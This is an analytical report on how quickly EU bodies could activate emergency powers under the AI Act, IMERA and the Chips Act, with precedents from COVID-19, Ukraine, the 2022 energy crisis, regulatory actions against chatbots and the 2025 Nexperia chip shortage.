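The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The latest dates are:

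- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several countries;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

These periods start when the provider learns of the incident or, where applicable, when the organisation using the system does. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

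The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that these can include product recalls. The authority must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, even if it has taken no action. If an AI system knocked out part of a power grid, the authority would have to respond within nine days of the provider learning of the incident. Article 79 sets no comparable deadline for the authority.

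However, like Article 82, this duty covers only high-risk systems. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but providers can argue that they have nothing to report until the definition of high-risk takes effect. Even then, Article 73 will require makers of medical devices, and some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

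### Which systems fall to the AI Office

The European Commission's *Article 75*, which the Omnibus largely rewrote, makes the AI Office the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another company in its group, developed;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or that are such a platform or search engine themselves.

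ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise be in this group, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The Portuguese company in the example used someone else's model, so national authorities supervise its chatbot unless a very large platform builds the chatbot into its own service.

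The division applies to providers, so a hospital or bank that uses ChatGPT remains under national supervision for its own conduct. The arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

#### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority and more. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, it can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and preserve data. Its officials can enter and seal business premises in the EU, with police help and a judge's permission if necessary. These inspections are of limited use against a company whose engineers and servers are all in the United States.

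The Office can also make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. The Commission can only request that OpenAI withdraw a model, but it can order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. Other companies could still use the model after such an order, and national authorities would remain responsible for most of those companies' products.

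The usual procedure for finding a breach is slow because the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file before deciding. But the Omnibus preamble confirms that the Office may also use the general powers in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, which include withdrawals and recalls. That appears to allow an urgent order before an infringement case is complete, subject to the company's right to be heard. The Office must notify the national authorities concerned before it restricts a system, but they have no veto.

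For AI built into a very large platform, officials are supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate and enforce the AI Act afterwards.

#### What a national authority can still do

If Lithuania's authority suspected that ChatGPT breached the AI Act, it would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request setting out the facts and the rules at issue, because the Act does not let it ban the chatbot. The Office must reply "without undue delay", and within four months at the latest, to say whether it will use its powers, but it has no deadline for using them.

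Four months is far too long in an emergency, but in a visible crisis the AI Office would probably move faster, and it can act without a request. The risk of delay is greater when only one country has noticed the problem and the Office is busy with other cases. National authorities also keep their powers under other laws, such as data protection law, which Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023.

If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

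Having a single authority makes sense for systems that reach the whole EU, and it avoids 27 parallel investigations of the same chatbot. It also gives much more work to an office that was already short of staff. The Omnibus states that the Office must have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

### Letting a system in early

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. An emergency clause, set out in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a national authority allow a specific system onto its own market before the assessment is finished. The authority needs a justified request and an exceptional reason, which can be public security or the protection of people's lives and health, the environment, or key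 industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

In an epidemic, for example, a country could use this clause to admit software that decides which emergency calls to answer first. IMERA's faster product approvals would not help here. A separate rule, described in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46*, lets police and civil protection authorities start using a system in urgent situations and request permission during or after its use.

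The clause matters little for now because the Omnibus postponed the duty to complete the check. From December 2027, the clause could help authorities bring in defensive AI quickly, but an unchecked system could itself fail during a crisis.

### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine had appointed both a market surveillance authority and the separate body that approves testing organisations by 17 June 2026. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither.

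Italy was the only large country among the nine. Germany's draft law still needed approval from both parliamentary chambers, and France had only a proposal. Poland's lower house had passed a law that month, but the upper house had not yet approved it. The count of nine slightly understates how ready countries were to act against a dangerous product, because Spain has had an AI supervisory agency since 2023 and was in the middle group only because it lacked the body that approves testing organisations.

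After a member state appoints an authority, national law usually still has to define the authority's powers and the penalties it can impose. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) surveyed 21 member states in June and found national AI laws in force in only four: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. About half had bills that would name authorities, define their powers and set penalties. Some of these countries have probably made progress since June. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a government that missed the deadline.

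A single capable authority can investigate a chatbot and order its provider to fix it across the EU. But if the provider refuses, every country has to enforce the restrictions on its own market. In the Lithuanian example, Austria would have to act by day 125 if the Commission upheld the ban. In June 2026, Austria had not yet appointed an authority to do so.

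## How many days activation takes, by the rules and on past form

The three laws contain many deadlines, but few bind the officials who decide whether to act. The Council has no deadline for voting on IMERA's emergency mode and does not have to vote at all. The Commission has no deadline for proposing that mode, issuing a chip order or asking for an AI model to be withdrawn. Any estimate of how long activation takes therefore depends on assumptions and on how fast EU bodies have moved in real emergencies, as well as on the legal texts.

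### The count

The count below starts on the day the responsible officials have enough evidence to act, so it leaves out the time they need to notice the problem, which can be long. It ends when the first measure takes effect. For a chip order, that is when the factory has to put that order ahead of others, well before any chips arrive. All figures are calendar days, so 10 working days count as 14 and 15 as 21.

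Where the law sets no time limit for a step, the fast case usually allows one day and the slow case 14, but these figures are guesses. For the Council's vote, the fast case allows two days, the time the Council took in March 2022 to activate temporary protection for Ukrainians. The slow case allows 30 days, based on a provision in IMERA that requires the Commission to try to propose any extension of emergency mode at least 30 days before it expires. The legislators apparently expected the Council to need about a month when a decision is not urgent.

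| Power and first result | Fast case (days) | Slow case (days) | Time limits in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERA: faster product approval | Board opinion 1 + proposal 1 + Council vote 2 + Commission act 1 = **5** | 14 + 14 + 30 + 14 = **72** | Committee normally gets 14 days' notice; the urgent procedure removes this |
| IMERA: priority-rated request | Board opinion 1 + proposal 1 + Council vote 2 + company accepts 1 + committee vote and Commission act 1 = **6** | 14 + 14 + 30 + 14 + 14 = **86** | Committee normally gets 14 days' notice; the chair can shorten this |
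| Chips Act: priority-rated order | Board meeting 1 + proposal 1 + Council vote 2 + rules on orders 0 + hearing and order 1 = **5** | 14 + 14 + 30 + 14 + 14 = **86** | Committee normally gets 14 days' notice before voting on the rules |
| AI Act, Article 93: withdrawal of a model | Questions 0 + evaluation 0 + hearing 0 + Commission request 1 + provider complies 1 = **2** | 14 + 42 + 14 + 14 + 14 = **98** | Hearing of at least 10 working days; urgency can postpone it |
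| AI Act, Article 79: national ban on a system | Evaluation 3 + hearing 0 + order and time to correct 1 + ban 1 = **5** | 28 + 14 + 22 + 1 = **65** | The same hearing; at most 15 working days to correct |

A step has a legal time limit only if the last column gives one. Most of these limits are minimum waiting times, which protect companies and governments from rushed decisions. No limit in the table requires the Commission or the Council to decide by a given day.

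Outcomes worse than the slow case are also possible. The Council can vote no, a company can refuse a priority-rated request under IMERA, and a small provider with no European assets may ignore the Commission.

### The two laws that need a Council vote

IMERA sets no minimum notice for meetings of its Board, though the Board's rules of procedure could. The Council can meet or, in urgent matters, vote in writing. Its internal rules require every government to agree to a written vote, so any one government can force a meeting by refusing. A meeting need not add much delay, since ministers can travel to Brussels within a day or two.

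IMERA's bans on national export restrictions start as soon as the Council's act applies, on day 4 in the fast case. All Commission measures involving companies take longer, especially when the Commission cannot use the urgent procedure. IMERA allows that procedure for compulsory information requests and faster product approval, but not for priority-rated requests.

Product approval is the quickest of these measures because no company has to reply first. An information request could also go out on day 5, but each company may get up to 20 working days to reply, so some answers might not arrive until day 33. Before sending this request, the Commission would normally have to ask companies to provide the information voluntarily. One clause of Article 27 seems to let it skip that step if the information it already has from other sources is insufficient, though a company could dispute that reading.

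The six-day timeline for a priority-rated request is optimistic. It is lawful only if the company accepts within a day and the committee votes in writing within another. Under the European Union's committee rules, any committee member can stop a written vote by asking for a meeting. If a qualified majority then opposes the act, an appeal would normally add at least 14 days.

A more basic problem with the six days is that IMERA permits these requests only for a "severe and persistent" shortage, and it is hard to call a shortage persistent in its first week. The six-day timeline therefore works only if the goods were already scarce before the count began. For a sudden shortage, several weeks seems more realistic.

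The Chips Act looks slightly quicker on paper because a single extraordinary meeting of the Semiconductor Board can discuss both the disruption and the Commission's plan to propose the crisis stage. The fast case takes 5 days, but only if the Commission has already adopted its rules on how priority-rated orders work. If it hasn't, a committee has to vote on them, and the normal notice period alone would extend the fast case to 19 days.

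The Commission also has to know which factory can make the missing chip. It can compel companies to answer questions about this only once the crisis stage is active, so collecting replies would probably take another week or two. For most chip shortages, though, how fast the Council votes has a limited effect on the total wait. If a factory needs four months to deliver, a Council vote in two days instead of 30 shortens the total wait for the first chips by about a fifth.

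### The AI Act's shorter path

Article 93, as the European Commission publishes it, contains no deadline and requires no vote, so its fast case is the shortest in the table. To finish in two days, the Commission has to treat a withdrawal as possible without a prior evaluation and show that the danger is too urgent for a hearing beforehand. If it does the first but not the second, the total rises to 16 days.

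An evaluation would add far more time, and the European Commission's *Article 92* sets no limit on how long one can take. The 42 days in the slow case are a guess at how long a competent team would need if the provider cooperated. The Office could skip the 14 days for questions when investigating a systemic risk, because it has to ask the provider for information first only when checking compliance.

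The Commission could instead issue an interim order under its procedural rules of July 2026, also in about two days. Industry opposed this power when the rules were in draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response, argued that EU law allows such interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. It also objected that providers would get no hearing. It warned that an order against one model could disrupt the many products that may depend on it, and could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

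CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power or at least require a hearing and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did neither in the final text. In the slower procedure that precedes a fine, it raised the minimum time for a provider to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

The objection about scope is strongest against moving from requesting a withdrawal, which Article 93 allows, to ordering one. The lack of a hearing may matter less than the association feared, because Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, would give a provider a good argument for being heard within days of an interim order.

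A national authority acting under Article 79 can also be fast, but its ban applies only in its own country. Extending the ban to the other 26 countries takes another 30 days to six months, depending on which rule the system breaks and whether anyone objects. Those countries can learn of the risk sooner. Regulation 2019/1020, in the version on EUR-Lex, requires an authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk to notify the Commission immediately through a rapid exchange system if the effects extend beyond its own country. Other authorities could then start their own cases without waiting for the objection period to end.

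### One weekend in March 2020

None of these fast cases has a precedent under its own law. IMERA is too new, the Council did not activate the Chips Act's crisis stage during the Nexperia dispute of 2025, and the Commission had not restricted any AI model by early December 2026. The evidence therefore has to come from older emergencies, starting with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

On 4 March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and other protective equipment, including to its EU neighbours. Ten days later, on a Saturday, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402*, which required a permit from a member state to export such equipment outside the EU. The regulation was published in the Official Journal the next day. By controlling exports at the EU's outer border, the Commission hoped to give governments less reason to block sales to one another.

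European Sources Online's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020) records that the Commission used the urgency procedure. A Commission statement, reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *COVID-19*, announced that member states would "now be consulted" about adapting the measure, so the consultation came after the decision. The legal basis was a 2015 export regulation that already allowed the Commission to require permits when essential products ran short. Officials had to decide which products to cover and write a few pages of text.

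Acting this quickly had drawbacks. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/568* (2020), the Commission had to amend the measure on 19 March, five days after adopting it, to exempt Norway, Switzerland and several other close neighbours whose factories and hospitals depend on trade with the EU. The original measure also lasted only six weeks. On 23 April the Commission adopted a successor under a different article of the same law, before the original expired on 26 April.

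This is the best evidence that the Commission can act within a day or two when it decides alone under a law already in force. But a permit requirement is easy to introduce quickly. Customs officers were already at the border, exporters had to stop and apply, and the Commission did not need anyone to produce or deliver anything. IMERA and the Chips Act leave the 2015 regulation in place, so the Commission could do the same again without waiting for the Council to activate a crisis mode.

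### Eight days after the invasion of Ukraine

The closest precedent for a Council activation comes from the Temporary Protection Directive, which the EU adopted in July 2001 after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It lets the Council declare a mass influx of displaced people, who then receive residence rights, access to work and other help without individual asylum procedures. As under IMERA, the Commission proposes activation and the Council decides by qualified majority.

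Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By 1 March more than 650,000 people had reached the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2022) reached the Council on 2 March. Ministers agreed the next day, and the Council formally adopted the decision on 4 March, a date that the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) also gives. It entered into force the same day, according to EU Monitor's *Implementing decision 2022/382* (2022). Legal protection was therefore in place eight days after the invasion began and two days after the proposal reached the Council.

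In those two days, governments also had to resolve a disagreement over non-citizens who had been living in Ukraine. They agreed that each country could protect some of them under national law instead. So 27 governments can negotiate a real dispute within 48 hours if they want the result badly enough. The vote was unanimous, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU introduces temporary protection for people fleeing war in Ukraine* (2022), although the directive required only a qualified majority.

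However, the Council had never activated the directive in the more than 20 years before 2022. Italy and Malta asked for it in 2011, when people fled the upheavals in North Africa, and members of the European Parliament called for it during the refugee crisis of 2015. The legal text was still the same in 2022, but by then nearly every government wanted to use it, including governments in central Europe that had resisted sharing responsibility for refugees in 2015.

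This suggests that the two-day Council vote in the table is possible for IMERA, but gives little indication of how often it would happen. Activating IMERA is also somewhat harder, because the Commission needs the Board's opinion first and the Council may have to agree on a list of goods and services, over which governments could easily have competing interests.

### Writing the law during the crisis

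When no existing law fits, the Council can sometimes adopt one quickly under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if serious difficulties arise in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council decides by qualified majority. Parliament has no vote, which removes the longest part of ordinary EU lawmaking. The article also allows financial help for a member state hit by a disaster or another exceptional event beyond its control.

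Article 122 is a power to make new rules, so it is not a standby instrument in the sense of IMERA or the Chips Act. It gives a useful comparison, because it shows how long governments take when they have to agree on the content of the measures as well as on whether to act. In 2022, as Russia cut gas deliveries, the Council used it for five energy regulations:

| Regulation | Proposed | Adopted | First practical effect | Days from proposal to adoption | Days from proposal to effect |
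|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting gas use by 15% | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 9 August 2022 | 16 | 20 |
| Cap on electricity producers' revenue | 14 September 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 1 December 2022 | 22 | 78 |
| Joint gas purchasing | 18 October 2022 | 19 December 2022 | 25 April 2023 | 62 | 189 |
| Faster permits for renewable energy | 9 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | 43 | 51 |
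| Cap on gas prices | 22 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 15 February 2023 | 30 | 85 |

The median time from proposal to adoption was 30 days, the same as the slow case for a Council vote. All five were adopted far faster than the Chips Act, which took 590 days.

Ministers agreed on the first regulation within six days, and formalities took up most of the remaining time. The 15% cut was easier to accept because it was voluntary, although the Council could make it compulsory later. Hungary and Poland voted against the regulation, and either could have blocked it under a unanimity rule.

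A long dispute over whether to cap gas prices held up the autumn measures. Several governments wanted a low cap, while Germany, the Netherlands and others feared that it would drive gas ships to Asia. On 24 November ministers agreed on the content of the regulations on joint purchasing and on permits, but they held both back until they could settle the price cap. This delayed joint purchasing by 25 days. A Council vote under IMERA or the Chips Act could be delayed in the same way if a government made its support depend on another issue.

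The measures also took time to start working after they were adopted. The revenue cap gave companies and national authorities almost eight weeks to prepare. Joint purchasing needed a platform on which companies could register their demand, and the Commission opened the first call for orders only in late April 2023, after winter had ended. By the time the price cap became available in February, gas prices had fallen far below the level that would trigger it.

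### Three cases against chatbots

Authorities have also acted against AI services under laws that predate the AI Act. On 20 March 2023 a software fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities temporarily ban the use of personal data. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and the other members confirmed it afterwards.

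OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the order. In April the Garante set out what the company had to change, and the service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The Garante finished its full investigation 20 months later, in December 2024, and fined OpenAI, which said it would appeal.

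The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the companies behind the service what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this completely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

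The authority issued its order against DeepSeek two days after sending the company questions, which is about as fast as an authority can act, but the order achieved less than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, while people who had installed it could keep using it and the website remained reachable. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and complied, whereas DeepSeek had no office in the EU and denied that the authority had any power over it.

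The Garante could also move faster because neither company had an EU establishment. When a company has its main EU office in, say, Ireland, the Irish authority normally leads and others have to work through it. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023, so each national authority could act on its own. Under the AI Act, the AI Office now has a similar leading role for ChatGPT.

The Commission acted more slowly on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were making Grok produce sexualised images of real women and of children on a large scale. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot within the next three days. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced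 the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU.

By then X had limited image generation to paying users and announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. When the Commission opened the case, it warned that it could impose interim measures if X failed to make meaningful changes, but it ordered no restriction. Public pressure and the threat of action in several countries may have achieved more in those weeks than any formal power. A final decision under this law can take much longer. The Commission fined X in December 2025 in a separate case it had opened almost two years earlier.

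### What made the fast cases fast

A ready text saves time. The Council took two days to activate temporary protection under the 2001 directive, and between 16 and 62 days to adopt each of the five energy regulations. But the directive went unused in two earlier refugee crises, so a ready text helps only once governments agree to use it. The energy regulations fit this pattern too, since the least disputed one was adopted fastest.

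Activation also seems to be faster when fewer people have to agree. The Commission on its own introduced export permits over a weekend, and the Garante's president stopped ChatGPT with one signature. However, the Commission also decided alone on Grok, and took 18 days to go from a preservation order to opening a case. The two authorities differed mainly in how they used their discretion. The Garante restricted the service on preliminary evidence and investigated afterwards, while the Commission first built a file that would stand up in court. The Commission had reasons for caution, since X was already fighting it over other decisions and the US government was accusing it of censorship.

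That difference matters for Article 93. The AI Act gives the Commission roughly the same freedom the Garante had, including the option to postpone a hearing. But the Commission also handled Grok, and its past practice suggests it would ask questions for several weeks before requesting a model's withdrawal, unless the harm was obvious and already happening.

The kind of measure also affects how soon results appear. Orders to stop doing something took effect within days if the company or the customs service cooperated. Joint gas purchasing, which required people to build something, took more than six months from the proposal. IMERA and the Chips Act rely heavily on this slower kind of measure.

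Ten cases are too few for a meaningful average, and five of them belong to a single energy crisis in which governments traded one regulation against another. An authority did act in most of the ten. Emergencies in which officials discussed a power and dropped it are less well documented, though the two refugee crises show that they occur. Political agreement, visible harm and a simple measure also tended to occur together, so their effects can't be separated with so few cases.

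Past cases do show that the times in the table's fast column are achievable in practice. The Council has voted within two days of a proposal, and the Commission has put a binding measure into force within a day of adopting it. A first IMERA measure therefore seems plausible within one to two weeks if an emergency frightens most governments at once. If governments disagree about the cause or who should bear the cost, one to three months is a better guess, and the Council may well not activate the mode at all.

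## What a chip shortage and a rehearsal showed in 2025

The Chips Act was two years old when Europe faced roughly the kind of shortage the law was meant to handle. In October 2025, a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia cut off cheap components essential to carmakers. On 24 November, after supplies had begun to return, officials from all 27 member states met in Brussels to rehearse their response to a larger, fictional shortage.

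The Council did not activate the crisis stage during the dispute. Even if it had, the Commission could not have issued priority-rated orders, because that tool was still not ready the following June.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch-based company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that control the current in almost anything electrical. It produces wafers (the thin discs on which chips are made) in Europe and ships many of them to China, where workers cut them up and package the chips at low cost. The finished chips return to Europe. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

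On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. The order let the minister block or reverse decisions by Nexperia. The government feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. The next day a court in Amsterdam ordered its own interim measures at the company.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. European wafers could still go to China for packaging, but the finished chips could not come back. The Dutch law is itself a kind of standby instrument, and its use set off the shortage.

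On 16 October, the carmakers' association ACEA warned that existing chip stocks would last only a few weeks. It said that other companies sold equivalent chips, but that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take months. On 29 October, it warned that assembly lines might be days from stopping. By then, Honda had halted production at a plant in Mexico.

The EU's response was mostly diplomatic. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič negotiated with China's commerce ministry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, met chip industry leaders and then, on 31 October, Nexperia's executives, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen in search of structural solutions for European semiconductor industry*. She called for better information sharing so that officials could anticipate disruptions.

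It is hard to say how much the EU's diplomacy achieved, because the United States was negotiating too. President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, and two days later the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's plants resume exports. On 8 November, 35 days after the ban began, Šefčovič announced that China would exempt chips for civilian use from its licensing requirement. The Dutch minister suspended the original order on 19 November.

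Supplies only partly recovered. The Dongguan plant could export again, but it lacked its usual European wafers because Nexperia's Dutch management had stopped sending them in late October over a payment dispute. Available chips were still being shipped in December, but the European Commission described the situation as uncertain.

### Why the crisis stage stayed inactive

In its June 2026 evaluation of the Chips Act, the European Commission wrote that some disruptions since 2023 had not qualified for the crisis stage, for example because they hit sectors outside Annex IV, the Act's list of critical sectors. It added that the Nexperia case had shown the need for a quick review of the evidence to establish whether critical sectors were in danger. It did not say which of these problems was decisive in the Nexperia case.

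Both probably mattered. Carmakers complained loudest, and car manufacturing is not in Annex IV. But Nexperia's chips are so common that hospitals, power grids and railways depend on them too, so there may have been a case for activation. To make that case, officials would have needed to know which medical suppliers used the chips, how many weeks of stock they had and whether they could switch to another brand.

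The Commission had built a monitoring system that could have answered some of these questions, but it had serious gaps:

- The main tool tracks dependencies through customs data. This can show that Europe imports a type of chip from China, but not which ventilator maker is about to run out.
- Companies and others have been able to report disruptions through an alert system since 2023, but they have made little use of it.
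- Several governments had not submitted complete lists of the most important chip companies on their territory.
- Participants in the Commission's workshops said that monitoring focused on manufacturers and neglected distributors and large users.

The Commission had signed a contract for outside help with this monitoring only in September 2025, the month in which the dispute began.

Companies were reluctant to share information because they worried that competitors might learn about their supply chains. National authorities reported that unclear explanations of how officials would use the data also put companies off. The Commission did not share most of its monitoring results with industry, partly because they were confidential and partly because it feared that bad news would make companies stockpile chips and worsen the shortage.

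The Commission could not compel companies to share their information because the Council had not activated the crisis stage. The day counts in the previous section exclude the time officials need to gather evidence. In the Nexperia case, officials apparently did not have enough evidence during the five weeks of the ban, so gathering it may take longer than all the formal steps combined.

### The task force

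During the dispute the Commission created a small subgroup of the Semiconductor Board, the Task Force on Situational Analysis. Eight member states volunteered experts for it, although a footnote in the same evaluation gives the number of states as six. The experts help the Commission collect and analyse evidence on fast-moving threats to chip supply, and report to the full Board. The Commission said that coordinating all 27 member states would be too slow for this work.

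This is a sensible fix. The Chips Act made the full Board the forum for handling a disruption, but in the first serious case the Commission found the Board too large for the initial analysis. A few specialists can hold a call within hours and agree on what the figures mean.

The task force has no power to make companies answer questions. It can speed up analysis of data officials already have, but their main problem in October was that they had too little. Its members also come from fewer than a third of the member states, so it has to ask the other governments about companies on their territory. By the time of the evaluation, the Board's three subgroups had held only four meetings in total.

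### The rehearsal of 24 November

The Commission held a tabletop exercise in Brussels 16 days after Šefčovič's announcement. Participants in such an exercise talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do, without moving goods or issuing real orders. Planning had taken several months, according to Institut Montaigne's *Rehearsing the EU's Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (2025), so it must have begun well before the Nexperia dispute.

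Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, leads the ChipDiplo consortium, which wrote the scenario and ran the exercise. The EU co-funds the consortium, and one of the other three members is the EU Institute for Security Studies. Both published accounts of the exercise come from the organisations that staged it.

The scenario was a disruption at major chip manufacturing hubs around the world. Every member state sent people from both the Semiconductor Board and the Council working party on industry, where national officials prepare ministers' decisions. Including the working party made the exercise more realistic, since its officials would probably handle a proposal to activate the crisis stage.

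The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, briefed each country on its own situation. Participants worked out what the shortage would do to European industry, especially critical sectors such as energy, health, transport and defence. They then discussed how to limit the damage, including with the crisis tools in the Chips Act. The exercise covered the alert and the preventive steps that lead up to activation.

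The European Commission drew two main conclusions from the rehearsal. The first, that the EU needs to prepare better and invest in reducing its dependence on other countries, is too general to help much. The second is that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise and reliable data on disruptions even before a crisis, so that they can prevent one. This conclusion is more convincing because it matches what had gone wrong in the Nexperia dispute a few weeks earlier, though participants were probably already thinking about data because of that dispute.

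They also had an easier task than officials in a real shortage, because someone had compiled a briefing for each country in advance. If data still seemed to be the weak point even with those briefings, the problem is probably serious.

The Commission also concluded that the Board's members had responded "proactively and cooperatively" and had shown they were ready. That is a generous reading of one day's discussion, because governments cooperate more easily when no car plant will actually close, and a national official in a working party cannot commit a minister to a vote. Neither account gives any times, reports whether the participants chose to activate the crisis stage or mentions companies taking part. The exercise therefore does not show how quickly the Council would vote, and it did not test the hearing that a chipmaker must get before it receives a priority-rated order.

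The rehearsal may have helped most by having officials from the two bodies work through the procedure together once. They should now know whom to call, which they did not in early 2020.

### How the Commission evaluated its own law

The Commission's evaluation covers the whole Chips Act from September 2023 to the end of November 2025, including research funding and factory subsidies. It rests on documents and data, 17 workshops, 17 interviews and several rounds of written questions:

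| Source | Replies |
|---|---|
| Open public consultation | 103 |
| Call for evidence | 209 |
| Survey of national authorities | 24 |
| Survey of research and design organisations | 17 |
| Survey of supply-chain companies | 16 |
| Survey of industrial chip users | 7 |

Early participation was low, so the Commission added workshops. Only seven chip users replied, which is the weakest part of this evidence, because the crisis stage should protect users and they know best when they are running short of chips.

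The timing may also have influenced the answers, because respondents were judging Europe's preparations for a chip crisis during the Nexperia dispute or just after its worst weeks. The surveys ran from 24 October to 24 November and the interviews from 4 to 19 November, according to the European Commission's summary of the consultation.

Respondents to the public consultation rated the law's provisions on monitoring and crisis response poorly. Of the 96 who answered that question, about 40% did not know or were not involved, and 30% thought the provisions did not meet their objectives, which is about half of those who had a view. By comparison, 62% thought the part of the law on factories and supply security met its objectives at least partially. People may judge a subsidy programme more kindly than a crisis plan they have never seen in use, but the high share of "don't know" answers is a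 problem in itself, because the crisis tools depend on companies knowing what officials will ask of them.

The Commission also stood to benefit from the evaluation's finding that it needs more power to collect data. It published the evaluation together with its proposal for the Chips Act 2.0, and insufficient crisis readiness is one of the two core problems it used to justify that proposal, as European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) notes. The Commission's admissions about its own unfinished work are easier to trust because they reflect poorly on it.

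### Which tools were ready

The European Commission confirmed in June 2026 that the Council had never activated the crisis stage. It then described the state of each of the three emergency tools:

| Tool | Ready in June 2026? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory questions to companies | Yes | A test of how the Commission would organise and analyse the answers |
| Common purchasing | Legally yes, in practice no | An operating procedure for the technical, legal and budget departments involved |
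| Priority-rated orders | No | Factories in operation that the Commission could bind, and the implementing act with the operating rules |

The missing rules are harder to excuse, because the Commission had had more than two and a half years to adopt them and they do not depend on construction schedules. Their absence also adds two weeks to the fastest timetable for a priority-rated order. Limited staff may partly explain the gap. About 20 Commission employees work on the whole Chips Act, while the American office for a similar law started with about 120, though it also had large subsidies of its own to hand out.

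The lack of factories that the Commission can bind is mostly temporary. In October 2025, four projects received the status that makes priority-rated orders possible: ams OSRAM in Austria, STMicroelectronics in Italy, and Infineon and the joint venture ESMC in Germany. The Commission wrote that facilities it could bind would operate only "as of 2028", but elsewhere in the evaluation it expects ESMC to start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. Infineon had planned to start production in Dresden in 2026. The Commission may therefore have a factory to bind earlier than it suggested, though a new plant would have little output to redirect.

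The pool is also smaller than it needed to be. In May 2024 a chipmaker applied for the status without any state aid, hoping to reassure investors. The status would have obliged it to serve Europe first in a crisis, but the Commission's officials concluded that it was ineligible because its plant was not the first of its kind in the EU.

There is no clear sign that any of this has changed since June. The European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, published on 17 November 2026, reported more than 20 approved state aid decisions, up from 11 in the evaluation. It did not mention any factory openings or the rules for priority-rated orders. The announcement was about investment, so the rules may exist even though it did not mention them. Until the Commission adopts them, however, it can use only one of the three tools without further preparation.

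### Did the law fail, or was restraint right?

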